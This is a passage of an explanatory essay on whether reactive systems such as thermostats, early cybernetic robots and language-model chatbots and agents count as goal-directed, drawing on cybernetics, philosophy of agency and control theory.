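# Do AI systems that act only when disturbed count as goal-directed?

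## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. When the room is already warm enough, the thermostat may do nothing for hours, until somebody opens a window or the night turns cold. Philosophers, engineers and machine-learning researchers have all considered some version of the question of whether it has a goal during those hours, and they disagree on the answer.

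When a thermostat leaves the heater off in July, some would say it has no goal, because it isn't doing anything for a goal to explain. Others would reply that it would still turn the heater on if the room cooled, just as it would in January. The same dispute arises over any reactive system, meaning one that acts only in response to a disturbance or an input and is otherwise idle. A chatbot seems to be one, since it produces nothing until a user sends it a message. Most of the terms used in the dispute come from the thermostat.

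### One turn of the thermostat's cycle

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees Celsius and the heater is a furnace with its own oil tank. Macmillan's *A Thermostat Regulates Temperature*, a figure in a biology textbook, describes how the device turns the furnace on or off in response to the difference between the room's temperature and a programmed value. Household thermostats usually start the furnace at a lower temperature than the one at which they stop it, because otherwise it would turn on and off all day. In this example, the furnace starts at 18 degrees and stops at 20.

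| What happens | Room | Error (20 minus room) | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is warm | 20 | 0 | off |
| A window opens and cold air comes in | 19 | 1 | off |
| The room cools further | 18 | 2 | on |
| The window closes and the furnace heats the room | 19 | 1 | on |
| The room is warm again | 20 | 0 | off |

The *system* is whatever part of the world is under study, and its *boundary* separates it from everything else. Here the thermostat, furnace and oil tank are inside the boundary, and the room and window are outside. Someone interested in the whole house could choose to put the room inside too, and the choice of boundary affects some of the answers about goals.

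A *disturbance*, or perturbation, is a change from outside the boundary, such as the cold air, that moves the system or its surroundings away from their current state. The *set-point* is the value, or range of values, that a regulating system acts to restore, here 20 degrees. *Negative feedback* is control in which the gap between the current state and the goal state causes actions that shrink the gap. A thermostat wired backwards, so that heat switched the furnace on, would create positive feedback, in which the gap keeps growing.

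A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to turn the furnace on at 18 degrees or below, turn it off at 20 or above, and leave it as it is in between, which is why the two rows at 19 degrees differ. The thermostat has this whole rule even in the warm room, where nothing has yet triggered the part about 18 degrees. That is the best argument that the idle thermostat has a goal. *Goal-directed* means acting to bring about or keep some outcome, and a *maintenance goal* is a goal of keeping a condition true. A system with a maintenance goal may have nothing to do when the condition already holds. Idleness in a warm room is therefore poor evidence against a goal, but it is no evidence for one either, since a brick in the same room is also idle.

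Physiologists call this kind of regulation *homeostasis*, a word Walter Cannon coined in 1926. Kuang and Naik (2026) point out in *How should we teach homeostasis?* that it was never clear whether Cannon meant the stable condition of the body or the mechanisms that produce it. Textbooks still differ. Here, a *homeostatic system* is one that keeps one or more variables near their set-points, whether by reacting to errors or by anticipating them. Body temperature, for example, fluctuates within limits around a set-point of 37 degrees. Kuang and Naik add that the set-point itself can shift when conditions change for long enough.

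The thermostat is the standard analogy for regulation around a set-point, but it makes biological set-points seem a little easier to identify than they are. A thermostat's set-point is shown on its dial, while a researcher has to infer a body's set-point from how the variable behaves, and that inference can be wrong. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, for example, disputes that blood calcium and blood glucose have set-points at all.

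### The 1943 classification of behaviour

Engineers had used negative feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines, but its use became more ambitious in the 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purpose in general as the reduction of a gap between the current state of things and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a scheme for classifying the behaviour of both machines and animals. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, deliberately leaving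 out the object's internal makeup. It then divides behaviour four times.

The first division is by energy source. Behaviour is active when the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive when that energy comes straight from the input or stays outside the object throughout. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that remains in the air around it. The furnace is active because its heat comes from the oil, even though cold air sets it off. Whether an electric heater on the mains is active is debatable, because the answer depends on where one draws the object's boundary. An object can store energy, sit still until something triggers it, and count as active when it moves, because the division doesn't depend on who or what starts the action.

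The paper divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition where the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A roulette wheel's behaviour is not purposeful, and its makers intend it not to be. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful either. People design clocks for a purpose, and a clock's movement is orderly, but it is not directed to any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can equally well be fired at random, so the goal is not intrinsic to its performance. The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the goal is part of how the machine works.

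Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and respond by appealing to voluntary action. They argue that a person who lifts a glass of water to drink selects the purpose and the muscles follow without separate commands, so purpose is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. That may be right about people, but it does little to show which machines qualify. The worry about interpretation also remains. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that measuring goal-directedness only ever shows how well some formal model fits a system.

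The paper then divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too quick for correction, and a machine set to hit a lamp may not sense light, so both are purposeful without feedback. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This seems to contradict the examples, but it most likely means that some signal from the goal has to arrive at some time, as when the snake sees the frog, even if none arrives during the strike. The torpedo corrects its course as it goes. Feedback does not guarantee success, though. A machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects will swing more and more widely until it misses. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as the glass nears the mouth until the water spills. Their behaviour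 still has a purpose even though they fail to drink.

The last division separates feedback with prediction from feedback without it. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Predictions also differ in order, which is the number of paths that must be forecast. The cat forecasts only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to forecast the paths of both the target and the stone.

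The paper never mentions the thermostat, but in its terms the thermostat's behaviour during the cycle in the table is active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive. De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, calls systems that steer by feedback "reactive" and those that also predict "proactive", which makes reactive systems one kind of purposeful system. The usual sense of "reactive" is wider. It includes a doorbell, which acts only when somebody presses it but corrects no error and aims at nothing. So a system that reacts may have a purpose, but reacting does not establish that it does. Acting without being disturbed does not establish a purpose either, since a wound clock runs all day undisturbed and still counts as a purposeless machine.

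The scheme cannot classify a thermostat in a warm room, because it sorts behaviour and an idle thermostat is not behaving. To attribute a goal to the thermostat at that moment, one has to establish what it would do if disturbed, either by reading its policy or by disturbing it. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that purpose as the scheme defines it is not purpose in the ordinary sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the 1943 paper with showing that goal-directedness can be a matter of structure, in which a system senses a gap and acts to reduce it, but finds that the paper left open the level at which agency should be analysed.

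### Three questions in one

Part of the trouble is that "does it have goals?" can ask at least three things:

- Does the system pursue an outcome?
- Is the goal its own, or did a designer or user supply it?
- Does the system start acting by itself, or does something outside have to set it off?

Whether a system pursues an outcome, who chose that outcome, and what starts the system acting are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same system. The 1943 scheme deals only with the first, and a thermostat does well on it. But the householder chose 20 degrees, and cold air starts the furnace. A heater on a timer comes on at six in the morning even if the temperature hasn't dropped, but somebody else picked the schedule. Shivering is a reaction to cold, like the thermostat's, but no designer or user chose the body's target of 37 degrees.

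Careful writers also merge the question of whether a system pursues a goal with the questions of what starts its action and where its goal came from. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an influential survey of software agents, lists reactivity and "pro-activeness" as separate properties of an agent, and describes the second as exhibiting "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative". Read strictly, this excludes systems that pursue a goal only when disturbed. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead builds the source of the goal into the definition. It holds that goal-directedness should not be reduced to a target that a designer assigns, and that the most basic goal is one an organisation generates for itself, to go on existing. Both usages are defensible, but failing to meet them does not show that a system pursues no goal. A thermostat fails the 1995 description because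 it does not take the initiative, and it falls short of the 2026 one because its goal came from elsewhere. The phrase *internally motivated goal* is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that the goal comes from within the system or that the system starts acting on it without an outside trigger.

Other recent work keeps the parts separate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system that entity uses to achieve it, and allows the two to overlap to any degree. In the heated room they hardly overlap. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from goal complexity. It defines autonomy as the ability to fulfil tasks without external direction, such as follow-up prompts, and goal complexity as the ability to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them down and planning over long periods.

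The answers matter in practice for AI. Rajcic and Søgaard describe detecting goals that would otherwise go unnoticed as a key aim of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that a system's level of autonomy helps determine where and when it needs oversight. Anyone who concludes that a system has no goals because it only responds to prompts risks leaving out a check that the system needs.

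### Six machines to try the tests on

The simplest case is a ball in a bowl. When pushed up the side, it rolls back and settles at the bottom. Under the 1943 scheme this is passive behaviour, because the push supplied the energy. But the ball returns about as reliably as the temperature of the heated room does, so it is an awkward case for any test based only on whether a system returns. The next case is the thermostat, followed by two machines from the early years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, finished in 1948, is a set of four linked electromagnetic units that changes its own connections when it becomes unstable. W. Grey Walter's tortoise, from about the same time, is a small wheeled robot that roams a room and steers towards moderate light. In notes printed in full in Holland's *The first biologically inspired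 robots*, Walter contrasts the tortoise with a typewriter or a computer that "waits for a human being to operate it".

The remaining two machines run on language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompted chatbot takes a user's message, produces one reply and stops. In a language-model agent running in a loop, a surrounding program carries out the actions that the model's output specifies, such as running a search or editing a file, and feeds the results back as the next input until the task ends. The same model can be used in either machine. *How are AI agents used?* attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure the system, not to the tools it can use. Whether the agent's next input counts as coming from outside depends on whether the boundary includes the surrounding program.

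## Deciding whether the system or its surroundings start the activity

Many people would refuse to call a thermostat an agent because cold air starts the furnace and the thermostat only responds. Some definitions of an agent also exclude systems that only respond. The robotics researcher Tim Smithers wrote in 1995 that agents can initiate an interaction with their surroundings as well as keep one going. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook of the same year defines an agent much more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which easily includes a thermostat.

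Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, collected these and other definitions and complained that most of them rely on words like "action" and "goal", which are about as unclear as "agent". They looked for what the definitions share and arrived at "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. From this they draw three conditions:

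- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to do it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates that activity by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to obey gravity, so gravity is no norm for it.

The individuality condition requires a system to define its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, and Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is true of clocks and most robots. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane.

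They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. They argue for sufficiency by saying that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent. This argument relies on an intuition that readers who already call thermostats agents will not share.

### Why energy and influence fail as marks of the source

Asymmetry matters most for reactive systems, meaning that the system, rather than its surroundings, must start the activity. One proposal is that a system acts when it gathers and channels the energy for what happens. By this test, a cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when currents carry it around a pond. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) distinguished active from passive behaviour in much the same way, and classed a bird's soaring as passive because the energy for it stays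 outside the bird.

Barandiaran and colleagues use a similar bird example to argue against the energy test. A gliding bird gets almost all its energy from the wind and steers with very small movements of its wings. It still gets where it is going, and most people would say that it acts. So a system can be the source of an activity even when something else supplies most of the energy.

Another proposal is to measure influence. If changes inside the system reliably precede changes outside it and help to predict them, then perhaps the system is the source of the activity. Such measures usually assume that the statistics stay constant over time and that the interactions are close to linear, which often isn't true. The proposal also faces a counterexample in which one person falls off a cliff and another dives from it. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance govern both bodies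 in the same way except for a split second at the edge, so a statistical measure would probably need a large sample of nearly identical falls to tell the two apart.

What the bird and the diver have in common is that each changes the terms on which the surroundings act on it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation, and they write it as three equations:

`dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)`

`dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)`

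`Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q`

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. The first two equations describe how each changes over time, and they are symmetrical because each state affects the other. Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, such as the position of the cliff edge and the diver's contact with the rock. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, during some interval T, the system's state changes p, a part of Q. With a few muscle movements, the diver goes from interacting with solid ground to interacting with air, and then falls freely. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would only have produced a hop, so the effect of an action depends on the rest of Q.

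The equations do not require the system to start the activity itself. S appears alone in the third equation, but by the first equation the environment has helped to shape S. A diver who jumps because a whistle blew still modulates the coupling. Barandiaran and colleagues ask only that the system modulate the coupling "at certain times, but not necessarily always", and in the extreme case it need only be able to halt an interaction. They also quote an account by Di Paolo in which an action begins when the system senses a negative tendency, continues as the system overturns it, and ends when the response switches off. A furnace that turns on when a house gets cold and off when it has warmed up comes close to fitting this account.

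Idleness between disturbances therefore does not disqualify a system, provided the processes that sustain it keep running. In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes that would run down if they stopped supporting one another. A sleeping cat may do nothing to the room for hours, but its metabolism must keep running, whereas a thermostat can sit idle all summer without any risk to itself.

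A weakness of the equations is that somebody has to decide what counts as a state and what counts as a condition of the interaction. The position of the thermostat's switch could be a condition p that the thermostat changes, or it could be one more variable in S, in which case the symmetry returns. Barandiaran and colleagues recognize this problem and reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, do not reduce to ordinary variables. That may be true of the diver, but it isn't obviously true of a switch.

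They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother warms | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

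A kitten has a norm for its temperature, set by what its body needs. When its mother warms it to that temperature, the kitten gets what it needs but is not the agent, because the mother does the warming.

A thermostat would probably meet the asymmetry condition, if its switch counts as a coupling parameter (p), since a tiny movement redirects a large flow of heat. It fails the individuality condition because a manufacturer decided what belongs to it. It also fails the normativity condition because a householder chose 20 degrees, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues want a norm that comes from what the system needs to keep itself going. The thermostat is therefore not an agent on their account, for reasons unrelated to its long idle spells.

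### Moving the boundary changes the answer

Whether a system starts its own activity or reacts to a disturbance can depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a robot heads for its charger when its battery runs low. If the boundary encloses the whole robot, the falling charge is an inner state, and the robot has started the activity itself. If it encloses only the control circuit, the falling voltage is a disturbance to which the circuit reacts. Similarly, a heater that comes on at six in the morning starts itself if its clock is inside the boundary, but responds to an outside signal, as a doorbell does, if the clock is outside. The search results that a language-model agent receives can also count as internal or external, depending on whether the boundary includes the search tool.

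Barandiaran and colleagues say that an internal module does not drive an agent to act, and that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, works as an outside constraint wherever it is. On this view, a heater's timer remains external to the heater even if a designer moves it inside the casing. The view explains why spasms don't count as actions, but it is demanding, because much animal behaviour also depends on local mechanisms that trigger in a fixed way.

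Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and they argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. A frame is a set of four choices, one for each property they think agency requires. They take these properties largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, but split normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it.

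They argue for each property separately. For the boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may or may not be part of the person depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program is similarly unclear, since it may include the random-number generator and the whole neural network or only the network's last few layers. For the source of action, they rely on a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that the result depends on which variables someone chose to include in the diagram.

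Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A rock's goal would be to roll downhill, and the goal of a broken thermostat whose output never changes would be to produce that output. Formally, in reinforcement learning, if a reward function gives zero for everything, all behaviours do equally well, so every system's behaviour is consistent with trying to maximise reward. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule such goals out. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy does.

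Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which combines these properties, also depends on the frame. Much of this is right. Whether the heater with a timer starts by itself depends on whether the clock counts as part of the heater. But they also call the choices arbitrary, and their examples don't establish that. Speed depends on the frame too, yet physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues say that they do not define frames mathematically and that it is unclear how to choose between them. Without such a definition, nobody can say which judgments about agency would hold in every reasonable frame.

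Some systems would probably get the same answer wherever the boundary is drawn. A ball in a bowl, for example, never changes how gravity acts on it, whether the boundary holds the ball alone or the ball and the bowl together. Somebody could pick a frame loose enough to give the ball a goal, but that frame would give everything a goal and so couldn't tell systems apart. Abel and colleagues themselves mention usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame. If some frames are better than others, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice.

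The deeper disagreement is over living things. The two papers hardly disagree about thermostats and robots, because Barandiaran and colleagues already think that people assign such machines their boundaries. Abel and colleagues take individuality to mean having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings, and then show that observers can draw many such boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues meant a boundary that the system itself produces. By their criterion, processes belong to the individual if they depend on one another and would die out if separated. To show that a bacterium's boundary is as optional as a robot's, Abel and colleagues would have to show that this criterion also leaves the choice open, which they don't try to do. Perhaps it does leave the choice open, since "depends on" is vague and the answer may change with the timescale.

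For a machine, it makes sense to first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, giving a reason for that choice, and then ask what starts the activity. Once the boundary is set, whether the system or its surroundings start the activity is a question of fact.

### The fireside cat and the tortoise

Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoise show the difference between waiting for a disturbance and starting activity better than the thermostat does, partly because their builders knew each other and argued about it. Ashby was proud of the homeostat's independence. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, he said that calculating machines only take orders, while the homeostat acts on its own in response to any change in its situation. That description weakens his claim of independence, since the ball in the bowl also acts in response to a change in its situation. According to Principia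 Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the homeostat comes to rest after a disturbance only when it has found a behaviour that keeps its critical variable within limits.

In *The Living Brain* (1953), Walter compared Ashby's homeostat to a fireside cat or dog that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. He called it *Machina sopora*, mock Latin for "the sleeping machine", to distinguish it from his own tortoise, *Machina speculatrix*, the machine that explores.

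Walter recalled in *The development and significance of cybernetics*, an article in *Anarchy* (1963), that his tortoise, too, was at first "passive unless stimulated". Even with a photoelectric "eye" and a touch-sensitive skin, it was no more lifelike than a telephone. He then gave it two motors, one to drive it across the floor and one to keep turning the eye and the front wheel, and it started to explore all the space it could reach. Walter thought spontaneous activity was the principal feature of living animals, from single cells to people, and that no artificial system could seem alive without some tendency to explore.

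*The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's *The Living Brain* (1953), describes two valves that amplify the signal from the photocell, each of which works a relay. Each relay sends power to the driving motor when it is on and to the steering motor when it is off. Relay 1 gets its power through a small headlamp, so it can run a motor only at half speed, while relay 2 connects straight to the battery. The signal from a moderate light must be amplified by both valves before it can switch a relay, and it then turns relay 2 on. The signal from a bright light is strong enough after one valve to turn relay 1 off as well.

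| Light reaching the photocell | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | on | off | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate | on | on | full speed | off |
| Bright | off | on | full speed | half speed |

In the dark, the tortoise creeps forward while its steering keeps rotating the front wheel, so it moves in loops. When the photocell detects a moderate light, the steering stops and the tortoise drives faster in whatever direction the wheel then points. That direction is usually slightly off, so the light slips out of view and the steering starts again. After most of a turn, the photocell detects the light again, now closer to straight ahead. Close to a bright lamp, the steering comes on at half speed and the tortoise swerves away.

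When the shell touches an obstacle, it closes a switch that feeds the valves' output back to their input, turning the amplifier into an oscillator. The motors then alternate between pushing hard and steering hard, about once a second according to Walter's notes in Holland, and the machine does not respond to light until shortly after it is free.

The surviving evidence doesn't confirm all of this. Holland studied photographs in which the tortoises carried candles that traced their paths. The photographs clearly show the tortoises approaching lights, but the circling near a lamp might only mean that the photocell kept losing its aim. The tortoises were also meant to recharge themselves. A weak battery would lower the amplification, so the lamp in the hutch would no longer repel the tortoise, and it would go in to a charger. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked. After the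 lamp set fire to the original hutch, the replacement never got a charging system.

The table shows fairly clearly that the tortoise's "spontaneity" comes from its driving motor, which runs in every row, so no level of light puts the tortoise to rest. A thermostat has a condition in which it does nothing, and Walter gave the tortoise no such condition. The two machines do behave differently as a result, but the difference in wiring is small and has little to do with where the machine's goals come from. The tortoise also needed a person to start it by pushing a lever at the back.

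The exploring does serve the light-seeking, though. Walter noted that a version with two photocells would make a better guided missile, because it would keep more closely to its beam. But somebody would have to aim it roughly in the right direction first, and it would not look around. The turning eye makes the tortoise somewhat less accurate but lets it find a light that nobody has pointed it at. It also keeps the tortoise from getting stuck between two equal lights at equal distances, because the eye meets one before the other.

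### Should a system that avoids surprise look for a dark room?

In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle built a wheeled version of Ashby's homeostat. His results suggest why regulation and movement don't always go together. The robot has to keep the light that reaches it above a minimum. About every three seconds, it checks the light and its motors, and if the light is too low or a motor is stuck at its limit, it picks new connections at random. An arrangement that lasts a minute counts as stable. Battle wanted a robot that sought out its goal, and he did get one that drove backwards around the lamp, circling it about every 6.7 seconds. But in many of the stable arrangements, the robot just spun on the spot. Battle remarks that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the light constant.

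The dark-room problem is the same difficulty on a larger scale. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep their *surprise* low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a creature's internal model gives to what it senses, so less probable observations have higher surprise. In a dark, quiet room nothing changes and every moment is easy to predict. It therefore seems that an animal that only minimised surprise should find such a room and stay there, but most animals do not.

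Friston, Thornton and Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on the model, so a constant input can still be surprising. If an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to having eaten within the day, a day with food has a surprise of about 0.1 and a day without it about 2.3. Staying in a room without food therefore soon becomes very surprising to this animal, even if the room is perfectly steady. An animal whose body and model are adapted to caves might well stay.

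This removes the contradiction, but the animal now leaves the room because it expects food, and that expectation plays the same role as a thermostat's set-point. If a theorist can add whatever expectations fit the behaviour, then "it minimises surprise" no longer predicts whether a creature will sit still or explore. Predicting that requires independent evidence of what the creature expects, for example from its body or evolutionary history.

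Another reply draws on later versions of the theory, in which a system chooses between courses of action partly by how much each would reduce its uncertainty. Sitting in the dark leaves it ignorant of what is outside, so it has a reason to go and look. It can therefore explore without an outside trigger, but if it already knew its world completely, it would need some other reason to move.

Either way, a system that works to reduce a gap may rest or roam, depending on what it is trying to keep constant.

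### A learning rule that makes rest unstable

Ralf Der and Georg Martius, who study how robots can organise their own behaviour, wanted a robot that would keep moving without being given a task. They call their principle *homeokinesis*, in deliberate contrast to homeostasis. It works on a robot with one wheel and a sensor that measures the wheel's speed, x.

The controller sends the motor a command y = tanh(cx). The function tanh is roughly a straight line for small values and flattens out at 1 and −1, so the command stays between those values. The robot learns the gain c, which sets how strongly the motor responds to the sensor. The robot also has a model that predicts the next speed will be a times y. The error of that prediction is ξ.

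If the robot simply learned to make ξ small, standing still would be an excellent solution, and it would end up in a dark room of its own making. Der and Martius have it work backwards instead. The robot uses its model to reconstruct the earlier speed from the later one, and it learns to make the error of the reconstruction small. Going backwards turns the error ξ into roughly ξ/L, where

`L = ac(1 − tanh²(cx))`

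is the factor by which a small difference in speed grows or shrinks in one step. The rule changes c so as to reduce (ξ/L)².

Dividing by L gets the robot moving. At rest x is 0, so L equals ac, and the rule can reduce the error by raising c. While ac is below 1, a small wobble of the wheel dies away. Once ac passes 1, each wobble produces a larger one, and the wheel begins to turn. As it speeds up, tanh flattens, L falls, and a still higher gain would increase the error. In this simple case, learning stops with ac at about 1.2, a little past the point where rest becomes unstable. If the robot can also learn a constant that it adds inside the tanh, the rule keeps pushing that constant against the current direction of travel until the wheel reverses. The robot then rolls back and forth without having been instructed to.

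If ξ were exactly zero, the rule would have nothing to act on and a resting robot would stay at rest. In practice ξ is never exactly zero because every sensor is noisy, so a tiny disturbance starts the movement and the robot amplifies it. Whether the noise counts as part of the robot depends, again, on whether the sensor is inside the boundary.

It is hard to say what the robot's goal would be. It has no target speed or location, and it does not keep to any direction it takes. The nearest thing to a set-point is the gain of its own control loop, which learning brings to a value just past the edge of stability. Someone could call reaching that value a goal, but it would not concern anything in the room.

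### Whether spontaneous movement is evidence of a goal

Parkinson's tremors show more clearly that activity can start within a system without being goal-directed. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, the person is a genuine individual and the source of the movement, which needs no outside trigger. The tremor still isn't an action, because it isn't guided by any norm of the person's. The wound clock also moves spontaneously and has no goal.

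Spontaneous movement impresses people because, when they see a machine set off across a room with nobody at the controls, they look for a reason, and a purpose is the easiest one to supply. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, reports that the tortoise caused great amusement at a scientific meeting by seeming fascinated by women's legs, presumably because nylon stockings reflected the light. Walter also attributed purpose to the tortoise, writing of "free-will" when it went first to one of two equal lights.

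Spontaneous movement can still be some evidence of goal-directedness when it changes with the outcome. The tortoise's looping in the dark looks like a search because the steering stops when a moderate light appears, starts again when the light is lost, and leaves the machine pointing more nearly at the lamp each time. If the tortoise did nothing but loop, the movement would look much like a fault. A clock's hands, by contrast, turn the same way whatever is in front of them. An observer has to move the lamp to find out whether the machine's movement depends on where the light is.

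## Disturbing the system to see whether it returns to a goal

Moving the lamp is one form of an old test for a goal. An experimenter picks a state the system might be aiming for, pushes the system away from it in several ways, and records whether and how it returns. For the thermostat, the candidate goal is a room between 18 and 20 degrees. The experimenter might open a window, carry in a tub of ice or wait for a frost, and each time the furnace should start and warm the room again.

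The experimenter also has to check what would happen without the system's help. A room chilled to 17 degrees in July will warm up even with the furnace unplugged, so its recovery is no evidence about the thermostat. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, includes this check by defining a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome unless the system compensated.

On this test, a thermostat that acts only when the room gets cold behaves as a system with a maintenance goal should. The first mark of goal-directed activity on the biologist E. S. Russell's list, given in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, is that action stops when the organism reaches its goal. Another is that action usually persists if the organism doesn't reach it. Acting only when disturbed therefore counts in favour of a goal, as long as the action, unlike a doorbell's ringing,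 works against the disturbance.

### Iron filings and Romeo

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, both take a fairly direct path. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, although a short detour around its edge would take them to the magnet. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo will change his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow the same path whether or not it leads to the magnet.

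Later philosophers described Romeo's advantage with two terms, which Tugby defines roughly as follows:

- *Persistence*: when something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.
- *Plasticity*: the system achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.

Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, repeats Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box will swim there if the maze is flooded. This is a good example of plasticity, because the rat reaches the same box with quite different muscle movements.

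The thermostat does well on persistence but less well on plasticity. It can warm the room from 5 degrees or from 17, but only by running the furnace. If somebody covers the heating vents, it keeps running the furnace, rather like the filings pressed against the card. Walter's tortoise is closer to Romeo because it can get around an obstacle.

### Matching the response to the disturbance

Sommerhoff gave a formal version of the test in *Analytical Biology* (1950), under the name *directive correlation*. The idea is that some earlier event affects both the system's surroundings and its response, and the two effects fit together so as to produce the goal. In the heated house, the earlier event is the weather, c. It affects E(c), the rate at which the house loses heat, and R(c), the rate at which the furnace supplies it. The goal, G, is a room near 20 degrees an hour later. The furnace's output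 is directively correlated with the heat loss if, over some range of weather,

`E(c) with R(c) leads to G`

`E(c) with R(c′) does not lead to G, when c′ calls for a different output`

On a mild day the house might lose 2 kilowatts of heat and the furnace supply 2 on average. On a freezing day both figures might be 6. Supplying 2 kilowatts on the freezing day would leave the room cold, and supplying 6 on the mild day would overheat it. In July the house loses no heat and the furnace supplies none, so on Sommerhoff's definition an idle furnace in a warm house is also giving the right response.

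The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). One of his main examples is the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. If someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove more from the blood, and if someone sweats, the muscles release more into it. When a change in one variable would move the blood away from 90 percent, changes in the others compensate.

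Nagel also required the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal", a condition that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces to Sommerhoff and calls somewhat obscure. The value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at that moment. For example, a room at 17 degrees is compatible with the furnace being on or off, because somebody could cut the wire between the sensor and the furnace. The thermostat has to be working for the cold room to turn the furnace on.

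### The ball that rolls back

Nagel needed the condition because of cases like the ball in a bowl, which seems to have both persistence and plasticity, though few people would say it has a goal.

The independence condition is supposed to exclude the ball because its position fixes the force that brings it back. In a shallow round bowl, that force is approximately

`F = −mgx/r`

where m is the ball's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, x the ball's distance from the bottom and r the radius of the bowl's curve. If r is 20 centimetres and the ball is 2 centimetres from the bottom, the force is a tenth of the ball's weight, and it can't be anything else. The disturbance and the compensation are really one fact under two descriptions.

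This seems right about the ball, but it is hard to turn into a general rule. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau tried several versions and found a counterexample to each.

| Version of the condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the air temperature changes the band's length |
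| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces must also be coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
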